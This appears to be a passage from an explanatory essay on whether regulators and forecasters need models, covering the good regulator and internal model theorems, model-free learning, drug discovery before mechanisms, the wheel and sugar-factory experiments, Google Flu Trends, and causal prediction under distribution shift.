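To prove this, imagine a regulator that tosses a coin in one state, which occurs 10% of the time, and the toss decides whether the outcome is A or B. The other states produce A for 60% of the total time and B for 30%. Overall, A happens 65% of the time and B 35%, so the entropy is 0.93 bits. If the regulator always chose A in that state, the split would be 70 to 30 and the entropy 0.88 bits, so tossing the coin wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only if the outcome stays the same. That variation achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator has one action for each state.

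Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because the function h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. John Wentworth, in the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copied the state of a very complex system would also count as a model. The proof also gives the regulator the exact state, so the regulator has nothing to infer. Wentworth shows that the proof still works if the regulator has to infer the state from other information. Even then, the theorem shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had first inferred the state, and a table listing the right action for each input would behave the same way. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

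Conant and Ashby also called controllers that wait for an error before acting "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They give the example of a cow in a stream of icy air, whose skin senses the cold and whose body produces extra heat before its blood has cooled. Responding to the cause gives the cow an advantage, but it still needs feedback. A centre in its brain responds if its blood does cool, which protects it against causes of cooling that its skin can't sense.

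### When a regulator does need a model

Wentworth gives conditions under which the best regulator has to store something that can reasonably be called a model. The regulator receives information and has to act later, after finding out which of many possible tasks it faces. It stores as little information as it can while still acting optimally. The tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states would change the best action in at least one task. Under these conditions, the regulator has to store the equivalent of the full set of probabilities. A doctor is in a similar position when taking brief notes on a patient without knowing what a colleague will later need to decide. The conditions don't hold for a thermostat, which has one task and always has the current temperature available.

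Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different approach. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Take a set R of combined states of regulator and environment, all of them acceptable, such that a system that starts in R never leaves it. When the regulator is in state x, the observer can say that it "believes" the environment is in one of the states y for which the pair (x, y) belongs to R:

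ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When sensor input changes the regulator's state, these beliefs change as they would for a consistent reasoner who is also allowed to forget things. The theorem covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies to every successful regulator, but only because it allows the model to be trivial. One of their examples is a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can say that the doorstop always believes the door is in some acceptable position, but learns nothing by saying so. By contrast, a detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on the evidence. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always begin by building a model.

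### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1975) proved a more useful result in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. If a controller removes the error completely, and keeps doing so when the system's parameters change slightly, it must use feedback from the variable it regulates. It must also contain a model of the process that generates the outside signals, meaning the disturbances and any changes in the target. This model describes how those signals change over time and may have little to do with how the heater or the house works.

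The integral controller contains the simplest such model, because its setting stays constant when the error is zero, just as a constant disturbance does. If the weather warms the room by another 0.3 degrees at every step, the controller in the earlier example leaves the room 0.5 degrees too warm. Engineers can remove this error by adding a second running total, which lets the setting keep falling at a steady rate even when the error is zero. To cancel a daily cycle of heat and cold perfectly, the controller needs a part that can oscillate with a period of one day.

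Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, argues in general terms that a controller must model the disturbance it cancels. A controller that responds only to errors receives no information from outside while the error is zero, but it must keep producing the output that cancels the disturbance. If the disturbance is changing, the controller must reproduce that change internally, or an error would appear. For linear systems, Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, describe a theorem that a controller which keeps the system stable achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains a suitable internal model.

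A controller's model doesn't have to be causal. The controller can cancel a daily temperature cycle without representing the sun, as long as it reproduces the pattern, just as Babylonian astronomers could forecast eclipses from the intervals between past ones. It doesn't need a model at all if a small error is acceptable, such as a room being half a degree too warm.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) sets out further assumptions that the principle needs. One is that the controller does not affect the source of the disturbances. This is reasonable for a heater, which does not change the weather, but not for a central bank, because people change their expectations in response to its policy.

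### Learning a controller directly

So far the designer has chosen the controller. A computer can also learn one by trial and error, in one of two ways. A model-based method uses the trials to estimate equations for the system, then calculates the best controller from them. A model-free method adjusts the controller directly, keeping the changes that seem to reduce the cost. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared how many trials each needs when the system is linear:

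x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise

Here x is a list of n measurements of the system's state, u is a list of m control inputs, and A and B are tables of unknown numbers. The controller sets u = Kx, and the task is to find the K with the lowest average cost. In the main comparison, the cost is the sum of the squared measurements, so the controller should keep x as close to zero as possible.

The model-based method feeds in random inputs, estimates A and B by least squares, and calculates K as if the estimates were exact. The model-free method, policy gradient, doesn't estimate A or B. It adds small random changes to its inputs, compares the resulting costs, and shifts K in the direction that seems to lower them. Because the costs are noisy, analysts often subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected cost.

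Tu and Recht calculated how the extra cost over that of the best possible controller depends on the number of trials, N, when N is very large. Each trial lasts T steps. The table leaves out constant factors, so its last column shows only how the methods scale.

| Method | Extra cost | With n = 10, m = 5 and T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the equations first | At most nm / N | 50 / N |
| Policy gradient with almost no baseline | At least T²mn³ / N | 2,000,000 / N |
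| Policy gradient, given the expected future cost of each state | At least Tmn² / N | 10,000 / N |
| Policy gradient, given the relative cost of each action | At least m²n / N | 250 / N |

In the last two rows, Tu and Recht supplied exact baselines that a real learner would have to estimate, and the model-based method still scaled better. They also proved that, for these systems, no method of learning K from such trials can scale better than nm / N. Estimating the equations first also beat a standard model-free method at the easier task of predicting the cost of a given controller, on every stable linear system, if the record was long enough.

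The main comparison covers only a special family of systems in which inputs are not penalized and can cancel the system's own motion at every step. Tu and Recht chose this family because policy gradient reliably finds the best controller for it, which it doesn't always do elsewhere.

The equations also had the right form. Tu and Recht mention the common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but eventually perform better, because errors in a model don't affect them. Their results concern only how much data the methods need. If a robot's joints stick in a way that no linear equation can describe, a linear model will stay biased however many trials it learns from, whereas policy gradient measures the controller's performance on the real robot. But theory can reduce variance, as it did in the lynx forecasts, and here the equations let the model-based method learn from every step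 of every trial.

A model-free method can still gain causal knowledge. The random nudges in policy gradient are small randomised experiments, from which the method learns how changing the controller changes the cost. The model-based method also gets its estimates from random inputs, and neither method learns how the inputs produce their effects.

However, the estimated equations are easier to reuse. If the owner later wants to save energy as well as keep the system steady, the model-based learner can calculate a new controller from the same A and B. A policy gradient learner that has kept only K has to run new trials. An engineer with one fixed task may never need the equations, but they become more useful as the number of tasks grows, as Wentworth's conditions would suggest.

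## Can treatments and techniques be improved before anyone knows why they work?

A model-free controller tries small changes and keeps those that improve its performance. Doctors and toolmakers worked in much the same way long before computers, and some of their best results came decades before anyone could explain them.

### Treatments that came before their explanations

In the early 1900s the German physician Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues made about 900 compounds and tested them on rabbits with syphilis. Compound 606 worked, and it came into general use in 1910 as Salvarsan. *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans* describes it as the first man-made antibiotic. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but no one showed how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making substances called prostaglandins.

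Drugs are still improved before anyone knows how they work. Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, describe lenalidomide, a blood cancer drug with sales of more than $12 billion in 2020. Doctors had noticed that thalidomide, a sedative notorious for causing birth defects, helped people with leprosy and was active against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Chemists altered the molecule to improve it, and American regulators approved lenalidomide in 2005. Several years later, researchers found that it attaches to a protein called cereblon and makes it mark other proteins for destruction, a mechanism not seen in any known drug. Chemists now use this discovery to design drugs that destroy proteins of their choice, an approach they probably would not have thought of by making more variants of thalidomide.

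Researchers may also understand a disease well without knowing how a drug for it works. Spinal muscular atrophy kills most babies who have its most severe form. It comes from a faulty gene, and people have a second, very similar gene that makes too little of the same protein. Two groups therefore screened compounds for any that raised the amount of the protein, without first choosing what in the cell the compound should act on. This led to risdiplam, which American regulators approved in 2020. Researchers know which viral protein the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir acts on, but this doesn't explain how one molecule of the drug can be enough for more than 1,000 copies of the protein.

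Doctors can use such drugs safely because randomised trials show what the drugs cause, not just what they correlate with, even when nobody knows how they work. In ordinary records, the people who take a drug may be sicker or richer than those who don't. In a randomised trial, chance decides who takes it, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck, including differences nobody has thought to measure. In Pearl's notation, randomisation makes P(Y | X) equal to P(Y | do(X)).

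### Fewer extra heartbeats and more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Cardiologists' plausible explanation was that a badly timed extra beat could set off a fatal rhythm. Flecainide and encainide suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. By 1985, however, safety data had linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, particularly in people who already had heart disease, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

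The researchers enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They randomly assigned 755 of them to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial was stopped after an average of 10 months because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The risk of death from an abnormal rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9). The size of the harm was uncertain, but there was little doubt that the drugs were harmful. A second trial, of a related drug, also ended early because of extra deaths.

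The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, but they could do that and still kill people. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of every 1,000 patients would die without treatment, and that suppressing the extra beats saves 10 of them. If the drugs also provoke fatal rhythms in 55 others, 75 die, which is 2.5 times as many. A doctor who checked only the heartbeat recordings would think the treatment was working in almost everyone.

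The mechanistic theory failed in CAST, but a surface model would have done no better. Extra heartbeats did predict death, and anyone who acted on that correlation would have prescribed the same drugs. CAST got the right answer because it tested the effect of giving the drugs and counted deaths instead of heartbeats. The theory may have been partly true, but it left out another effect of the drugs, and nobody could have known from the theory alone how much that effect mattered.

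The trial didn't show who else the drugs would harm. Guidelines later warned against flecainide and similar drugs for people with many other kinds of heart disease, but *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that no relevant data supported these warnings. It attributes the deaths in CAST to scarred heart muscle and a poor blood supply, at a time when few patients had had blocked arteries reopened or bypassed. If that is right, some people without this damage could take flecainide safely. The guidelines' caution was still understandable, because doctors who know that a drug killed one group of patients, but aren't sure how, have little basis for calling it safe in another.

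### Searching by effect or by target

Since the 1980s most drug companies have preferred to start from a theory. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein they think drives the disease, and look for compounds that act on it. The older approach, phenotypic discovery, is to look for compounds that have the desired effect on cells, animals or patients and work out the mechanism later.

In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony compared the two approaches using new drugs that American regulators had approved between 1999 and 2008. Of these drugs, 75 were first in class, meaning that they worked in a new way, and 50 of those were small molecules, which chemists can usually make into a pill. Researchers had found 28 of the 50 by their effects and only 17 through a target, even though the industry had concentrated on targets for years. But of the 164 drugs that followed an existing one, they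 had found 83 through a target and only 30 by their effects. This makes sense, because once a first drug has worked, other companies can aim at the same target with some confidence.

Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis repeated the count in 2014 for a longer period, 1999 to 2013, and got nearly the opposite result. According to *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery*, they attributed 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based discovery and only eight to phenotypic screening. Much of the difference comes from how they sorted the drugs. Their 78 included 33 biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies, whereas Swinney and Anthony had counted 25 biologics separately. Adding those 25 to the target-based drugs would have changed the earlier count from 28–17 in favour of observed effects to 42–28 in favour of targets. Eder's team also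 separated out 25 drugs that chemists had developed from compounds with known effects on the body, without a target in mind. If the question is whether researchers needed a theory of the target, these drugs belong with the eight from phenotypic screening.

A count of approvals around 2000 also mostly compares an established method with a new one, because work on those drugs began decades earlier. In Eder's count, target-based drugs typically took 20 years to get from the first idea to approval, and drugs found without a target took 25. Nearly all of the latter originated before 1985, when the tools for the target-based approach were only just becoming available.

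Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years. *A Knowledge‐Guided Graph Learning Approach Bridging Phenotype‐ and Target‐Based Drug Discovery* reports that, by this count, purely target-based tests had led to only 123 of 1,144 approved small-molecule drugs. For much of those 150 years, however, nobody could have screened for a target. These counts also leave out projects that failed. If companies ran ten target-based projects for every phenotypic one, equal numbers of drugs from each would mean that phenotypic projects succeeded ten times as often.

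The counts show that researchers have found many important drugs without a theory of how they would work, and that this continued after the theories became available. The counts are much weaker evidence about which approach a company should choose today. Vincent and colleagues point out that many of the older successes were lucky observations in patients, such as the side effects that led to the present uses of sildenafil (Viagra) and the hair-loss drug minoxidil. Planned searches for new uses of existing drugs have so far produced no approved uses.

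Chemists have started to automate the search for molecules by their effects. Piticari, Griggs and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm-driven, phenotype-directed bioactive molecular discovery*, had a robot run 80 chemical reactions, then tested the products on human cells before working out what the products were. They stained the cells with six dyes and had a computer measure 579 features of the cells' appearance. At the lowest dose, five products changed the cells substantially. An algorithm used these results to choose the next reactions, some similar to the successful ones and others from unexplored combinations.

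This work did rely partly on explanation. Four of the five changed the cells in the same way as drugs already known to act on tubulin, a protein in the cell's internal scaffolding, and the researchers set the algorithm to search for more like them. Without earlier work on how those drugs act, the researchers would have had little idea which of the altered cells were worth pursuing.

### How well do correlations anticipate trials?

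Trials are slow and expensive, so it would be useful to know how often a correlation in existing records gives the same answer. In *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that even the best correlational research hardly beats a coin flip at predicting the results of randomised experiments. One of the essay's examples is a 1987 study by Thomas Fraker and Rebecca Maynard, who had both randomised and non-randomised data on government job schemes. They estimated the effects from the non-randomised data in 12 ways. For one scheme, none of the 12 estimates was reasonably close to the randomised result, and for another, four were.

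Gwern suggests that this happens because correlations outnumber causes. Suppose that family wealth affects ten things about a child, and none of the ten affects any other. Those ten things still form 45 pairs that correlate, because wealth affects both things in each pair. With 20 things, there are 190 such pairs. Someone who picks a correlation at random will therefore usually pick one in which changing one thing does not change the other.

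But the argument depends on the shape of the network. If each of ten things causes the next, like a row of dominoes, then in all 45 pairs one thing is a cause of the other. Researchers also don't pick correlations at random, since they have some idea of what might affect what. Gwern offers the explanation as speculation and admits to having no proof that correlations multiply faster than causes in real networks. Gwern also acknowledges that good data on the question are rare.

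Medical research gives more encouraging results. A 2014 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, pooled 14 earlier comparisons of trials with observational studies, in which researchers analyse treatments they did not assign. The two kinds of study differed by about 8% on average in their odds ratios, a measure of a treatment's effect, and chance could explain the gap. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a small average difference.

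A project called RCT-DUPLICATE avoids this problem by comparing results one trial at a time. Its researchers used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials, and reported in 2023 that their estimates correlated with the trials' results at 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16.

Those estimates relied on causal knowledge as well as correlations. The researchers needed it to choose patients who would have qualified for the trial, to compare people starting one treatment with similar people starting another, and to adjust for differences that might affect the outcome. Their task was also easier than Fraker and Maynard's, because two patients prescribed different drugs for the same illness are probably more alike than someone who joins a job scheme and someone who doesn't. Gwern's coin-flip odds are therefore too pessimistic for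 careful studies of drugs, but they may be about right for raw correlations in social policy.

### The wheel experiment

People have also improved tools they didn't understand. A good bow depends on the wood, its thickness, its curve and much else, and early bow-makers probably didn't work out how all of these interact. Some researchers think human technology comes mainly from our talent for causal reasoning. Others think people copy what works, keep small improvements and pass them on, so a tool can get better without anyone understanding why it works.

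Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the second idea in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Two things determine how fast the wheel covers the track. It is easier to spin if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if the weights are placed unevenly so that its centre of mass starts high.

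French university students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if they and the next person in the chain did well. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Five pairs tested whether they understood the effect of moving weights towards the axle, and the other five tested whether they understood the effect of the centre of mass.

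On the last attempt, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the increase was roughly 70% of what was possible. The average score for understanding was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth. The researchers considered these scores better than guessing but found no improvement along the chains.

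In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, 32 got one that covered a single factor, and 18 got something irrelevant.

The incomplete theories did affect what students understood. Students who read that weights should be near the axle built compact, balanced wheels, and later understood that factor better and the centre of mass worse. Those who read a theory about the centre of mass showed the reverse. Derex and colleagues think this happened because the theories limited what students tried. Some students without a theory also happened to build only balanced wheels, so they never saw what an unbalanced one does, and they too did better on the questions about weights near the axle.

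All these students ran experiments in which they moved a weight, timed the wheel and learned what the change did, so they had black-box causal knowledge of the arrangements they tried. They also had some useful intuitions from the start, since they mostly kept the centre of mass in the middle of the wheel or in the quarter where it helps most. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin made this objection in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*: "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques."

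François Osiurak and colleagues hold that people improve tools through technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects act on each other. They repeated part of the wheel experiment and reported in 2021 that students' understanding rose along with the speed of the wheels. This casts doubt on the claim that understanding doesn't improve, but it doesn't settle whether the students needed that understanding to make the wheels faster. They may have learned some physics from the better wheels.

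### The sugar factory

The wheel keeps still while someone thinks about it, but many systems don't. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to run a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ. The output followed a rule that nobody told them:

P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1)

Here P is the output in thousands of tonnes, W is the number of workers in hundreds, and both run from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also moved the output up or down by 1,000 tonnes. The goal was to keep output at 9,000 tonnes.

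The rule is awkward because the right number of workers depends on the last output. If the factory has just made 7,000 tonnes and there is no random variation, a manager who hires 900 workers every time will alternate between 11,000 and 7,000 tonnes. One who hires 800 will reach the target of 9,000 at once and can stay there by hiring 900 from then on. With workers counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tonnes, the solution is always to choose the number halfway between the last output and the target, W = (9 + P(t−1)) / 2.

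With practice, people got better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about it, such as what the output would be after a given change in the workforce. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. People who controlled the factory well tended to answer slightly worse. Berry and Broadbent's results encouraged the idea that people learn in two ways, one conscious and one unconscious, and that unconscious learning can be enough for control.

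*Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995), co-written by one of the original researchers, proposed a simpler explanation. A good manager soon reaches the target and stays near it, and so sees only a few of the factory's possible changes, while a bad manager keeps missing the target and sees many more. The questions cover the whole range, so the bad manager may know more of the answers.

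They tested this on 38 students over two rounds of 30 turns. In the second round, students who hit the target more often had seen fewer different changes (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more changes answered more questions correctly (0.37). The direct correlation between hitting the target and answering correctly was only −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The original evidence was also weaker than its reputation suggests. Nine of Berry and Broadbent's ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was statistically significant, but only one was significant on its own.

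Buchner and colleagues then looked for a subgroup that fitted their theory better. Among 28 of the students, the correlation between control and answers was −0.73, but this means little because they had used those two scores to choose the subgroup. The number of changes each student had seen was also strongly related to both scores in this group, which is better evidence because they hadn't used that number to choose it. The remaining ten students had mostly done well at both tasks or badly at both. A few may have worked out the rule, which would have let them run the factory and answer any question about it.

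A second experiment partly contradicted them. Some students got a new target in each of three rounds so that they would see more of the factory. They saw an average of 39.5 different changes, compared with 31.1 for students who kept one target, but they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 compared with 9.7. Seeing more changes isn't enough if people see each one too briefly to remember it.

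Psychologists still disagreed about what the managers knew. Marescaux (1997) reviewed the evidence in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* and concluded that people have conscious access to what they learn in the sugar factory. Dienes and Berry (1997) maintained that people can learn to hold a system at a target without being able to freely describe how they choose their actions. Both could be right, since a person may recognise the correct answer to a specific question but be unable to state a general rule.

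A manager could do well in the factory by remembering a short list of rules, such as "after 7,000 tonnes, hire 800 workers". These rules are causal knowledge, learned by acting and watching the result, and they are enough for one target. With a new target, the manager would have to start learning again, like a policy gradient learner that has kept only K.

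## Do causal models hold up better when conditions change?

The correlations a forecaster uses, like the sugar factory managers' rules, can fail when conditions change. Causal models ought to be more reliable, because a cause should keep producing its effect even in conditions that nobody has recorded.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google began estimating how much flu there was in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive one to two weeks late. Google's engineers took the 50 million most common searches, checked how closely each had followed the CDC's figures since 2003, and kept the best 45. They then fitted a single line:

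log-odds of a flu-like visit = a + b × log-odds of a flu-related search

On weeks that the engineers had held back for testing, the estimates correlated with the CDC's figures at 0.97.

Flu Trends then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but the new version estimated the winter 2012–13 peak at about twice the CDC's figure. In a 2014 article in *Science*, David Lazer and three colleagues reported that Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The model's average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary regression on the time of year and earlier CDC figures.

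In 2022 Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and three colleagues tested an even simpler method, which predicts that this week's figure will equal the latest one available. Between 2007 and 2015 its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends.

People search for flu because they are ill, but also because it is in the news or because a website prompts them. Lazer's team suspected that Google had increased the number of flu searches when it began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses. With 50 million candidate search terms, some will also match the flu season by chance. For example, the engineers had to throw out searches about high school basketball, which is played in winter.

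The simple rule is also a surface model, so its success isn't evidence for causal models. It did well because it starts again from each new official figure, so its errors don't build up. The searches also contained useful information. When Lazer's team combined Flu Trends with the delayed CDC figures, the average error fell to 0.23, lower than with either alone.

### One cause and one effect

A small example shows when an effect such as a search is worth using. Let x₁ be a cause of y, and x₂ an effect of y:

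y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = y + noise

For instance, y could be how ill a patient is, x₁ the dose of a poison and x₂ a laboratory reading. The two noise terms are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

A forecaster who uses only the cause predicts that y will equal x₁, with an average squared error of 1. The reading, x₂, predicts y equally well, and the two errors are independent, so the best forecast from both is their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, which has an average squared error of 0.5.

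Now suppose that the hospital changes laboratories and the readings come out too high by s. The average is then too high by s/2, which adds s²/4 to the squared error:

error using both = 0.5 + s²/4

This passes 1 when s is √2, so the surface model outperforms the causal model until the shift reaches about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise in the reading.

If patients instead start taking larger doses, y and x₂ rise with x₁ and neither forecast gets worse. But if something unmeasured raises y by c, the forecast from the cause misses the whole increase, and its error is 1 + c². The forecast from both x₁ and x₂ misses only half, because the reading x₂ rises with y, so its error is 0.5 + c²/4. When c is 2, the errors are 5 and 1.5. A change in people's expectations, as in the Lucas critique, can shift an outcome in this way. The cause is the safer predictor only if the outcome keeps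 responding to it as before.

Simulations that favour causal predictors usually shift only a feature that is an effect of the outcome or happens to correlate with it, and they shift it a lot. In one simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an object's shape determines its label, while its colour is only correlated with the label in the training data. When the correlation between colour and label was strongest, a model that could use both features got nearly everything right in training but only 14% right in the new conditions, much worse than tossing a coin. A model that used only shape got about 85% right in both.

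### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Forecasters often don't know which variables are causes. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction, a method for finding causes by comparing data from several settings, such as different hospitals. An analyst tries every possible set of predictors and checks whether its relationship with y is the same in each hospital. The analyst then keeps only the predictors that belong to every set that passes. Under certain conditions, these are all causes of y.

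Suppose two hospitals differ in their patients' typical dose and in how their laboratories calibrate the readings. Any set that includes x₂ generally fails, because the calibration changes the relationship between x₂ and y. The empty set also fails, because patients are more ill on average where doses are higher. Only the set containing x₁ alone passes. But if doses are the same in both hospitals, the empty set passes too. No predictor then belongs to every passing set, so the method selects none.

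Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, say that in practice this often happens, or the method finds only a few of the causes. In their main example, y has two causes, but only one differs between the settings in the training data, so the method finds only that one. If the other cause later shifts, the error of a forecast that leaves it out can grow without limit.

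They also show that a stable forecast can use more than causes. In a skin cancer example, one symptom looks different in people with different skin tones, while another may look the same in everyone. If it does, a forecaster can safely use it in a new population. In their simplified version, using the two causes alone gives an error of 1, and adding the stable symptom cuts it to 0.5. Adding the unstable symptom as well gives an error of 1/3 + t²/9, where t is the size of the shift, so using everything is best until t reaches about 1.22.

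### Anchor regression

A forecaster can also reduce the weight on an unreliable predictor without dropping it altogether. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a way to do this. The "anchor" is a variable that records where the data come from, such as the hospital. When the anchor divides the cases into groups, the method chooses the coefficients that minimise

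Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) × Σ n_g × (average error in group g)²

The first sum is over all cases and the second is over groups, where n_g is the number of cases in group g. The second sum penalizes a model whose predictions are regularly too high in one hospital and too low in another, and the analyst sets the size of this penalty by choosing γ.

If γ is 1, the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the estimates approach those of instrumental variables regression, which uses only variation from the anchor. The instrumental variables estimates are the causal coefficients if the anchor affects y only through the predictors and produces enough variation in them. Anchor regression doesn't need these conditions to give robust forecasts, but without them its coefficients may not be causal.

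For linear systems, Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that each value of γ gives the lowest worst-case error over a range of shifts. These shifts resemble the differences between the groups in the training data, but their squared size can be up to γ times as large.

In the poison example, suppose one hospital's readings are 0.5 too high and the other's are 0.5 too low. Anchor regression gives the reading a weight of 1 / (2 + 0.25γ) and the dose the remaining weight. An analyst preparing for readings that are wrong by 2, four times as much, would set γ to 16, which lowers the reading's weight from nearly a half to a sixth. The table compares the errors for shifts of different sizes.

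| Shift in the reading | Cause only | Cause and effect, equal weights | Anchor regression prepared for that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.75 | 0.91 |

Anchor regression predicts better than the cause alone in every row, but only because the analyst has guessed the size of the shift correctly. If the analyst prepares for a shift of 1 and the actual shift is 3, the error is 1.56.

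The causal coefficients are the safest choice for someone who can't put any limit on the shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write this as

b_causal = argmin over b of max over F of E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²]

Here F ranges over everything that could happen if someone intervened on the predictors, however strongly. If a forecast puts any weight on x₂, a large enough shift in x₂ can make its error arbitrarily large. With no weight on x₂ and a weight of 1 on x₁, the error stays at 1. *Invariant models for causal transfer learning* proves a similar result for forecasts based on any set of predictors whose relationship with the outcome stays the same.

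This guarantee covers interventions on the predictors but not changes to the outcome's own equation. It holds for arbitrarily large shifts, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that real shifts are seldom that large. When shifts are smaller, using the causal coefficients sacrifices accuracy to protect against large shifts that may never happen.

### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested whether predictions based on causes hold up better when conditions change. They used 16 tasks, including predicting who is unemployed, who has diabetes and which patients will return to hospital. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, the groups differed by race.

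The researchers sorted the features using published research and expert advice. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the outcome was unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, four of the 25 features qualified: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider list of 17 "arguably causal" features also included some, such as obesity and diet, that may affect diabetes but may also change because of it. The full set also included likely effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

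In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, or tied for most accurate within the margin of error, in both the familiar groups and the new ones. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new groups than models restricted to the causal features. The causal models held up better only in predicting hospital deaths, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

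Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the outcome. These features alone sometimes predicted extremely poorly in new groups, but adding them to the causes improved accuracy there in all five tasks. The poison example shows the same pattern when the shift is small, because a reading can improve a prediction based on a cause even if the reading isn't stable.

Methods designed to find or exploit causes didn't help. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found possible causes in only one. Another algorithm listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result. In a task about predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, accuracy in new groups improved when the researchers removed the skill the question tested, one of the clearest causes in the study, from the model's inputs.

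The strict causal lists were sometimes so short that models using them were unlikely to predict well. In two intensive care tasks, the lists included only five of 7,491 features. In seven of the 16 tasks, models using the strict lists did little more than predict the more common outcome. The wider lists allow a fairer comparison, and *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for them on eight of the same datasets. The table gives average accuracy in new groups, in per cent.

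| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (trains for the worst-off group) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM (looks for a stable relationship) | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (evens out errors between groups) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Using every feature still gives the best result, but only by 0.3 percentage points, and the wider causal list did slightly better with three of the five methods. These averages come from randomly chosen settings for each method, so tuning could change the order. There is strong evidence that keeping only the features everyone agrees are causes hurts performance, but much weaker evidence that features with no plausible causal role help a great deal.

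### Why the causes weren't enough

Nastl and Hardt think their results are consistent with the theory, because datasets like theirs rarely meet its assumptions, which include measuring all the causes. In their simulations, causal features did best only after a strong shift.

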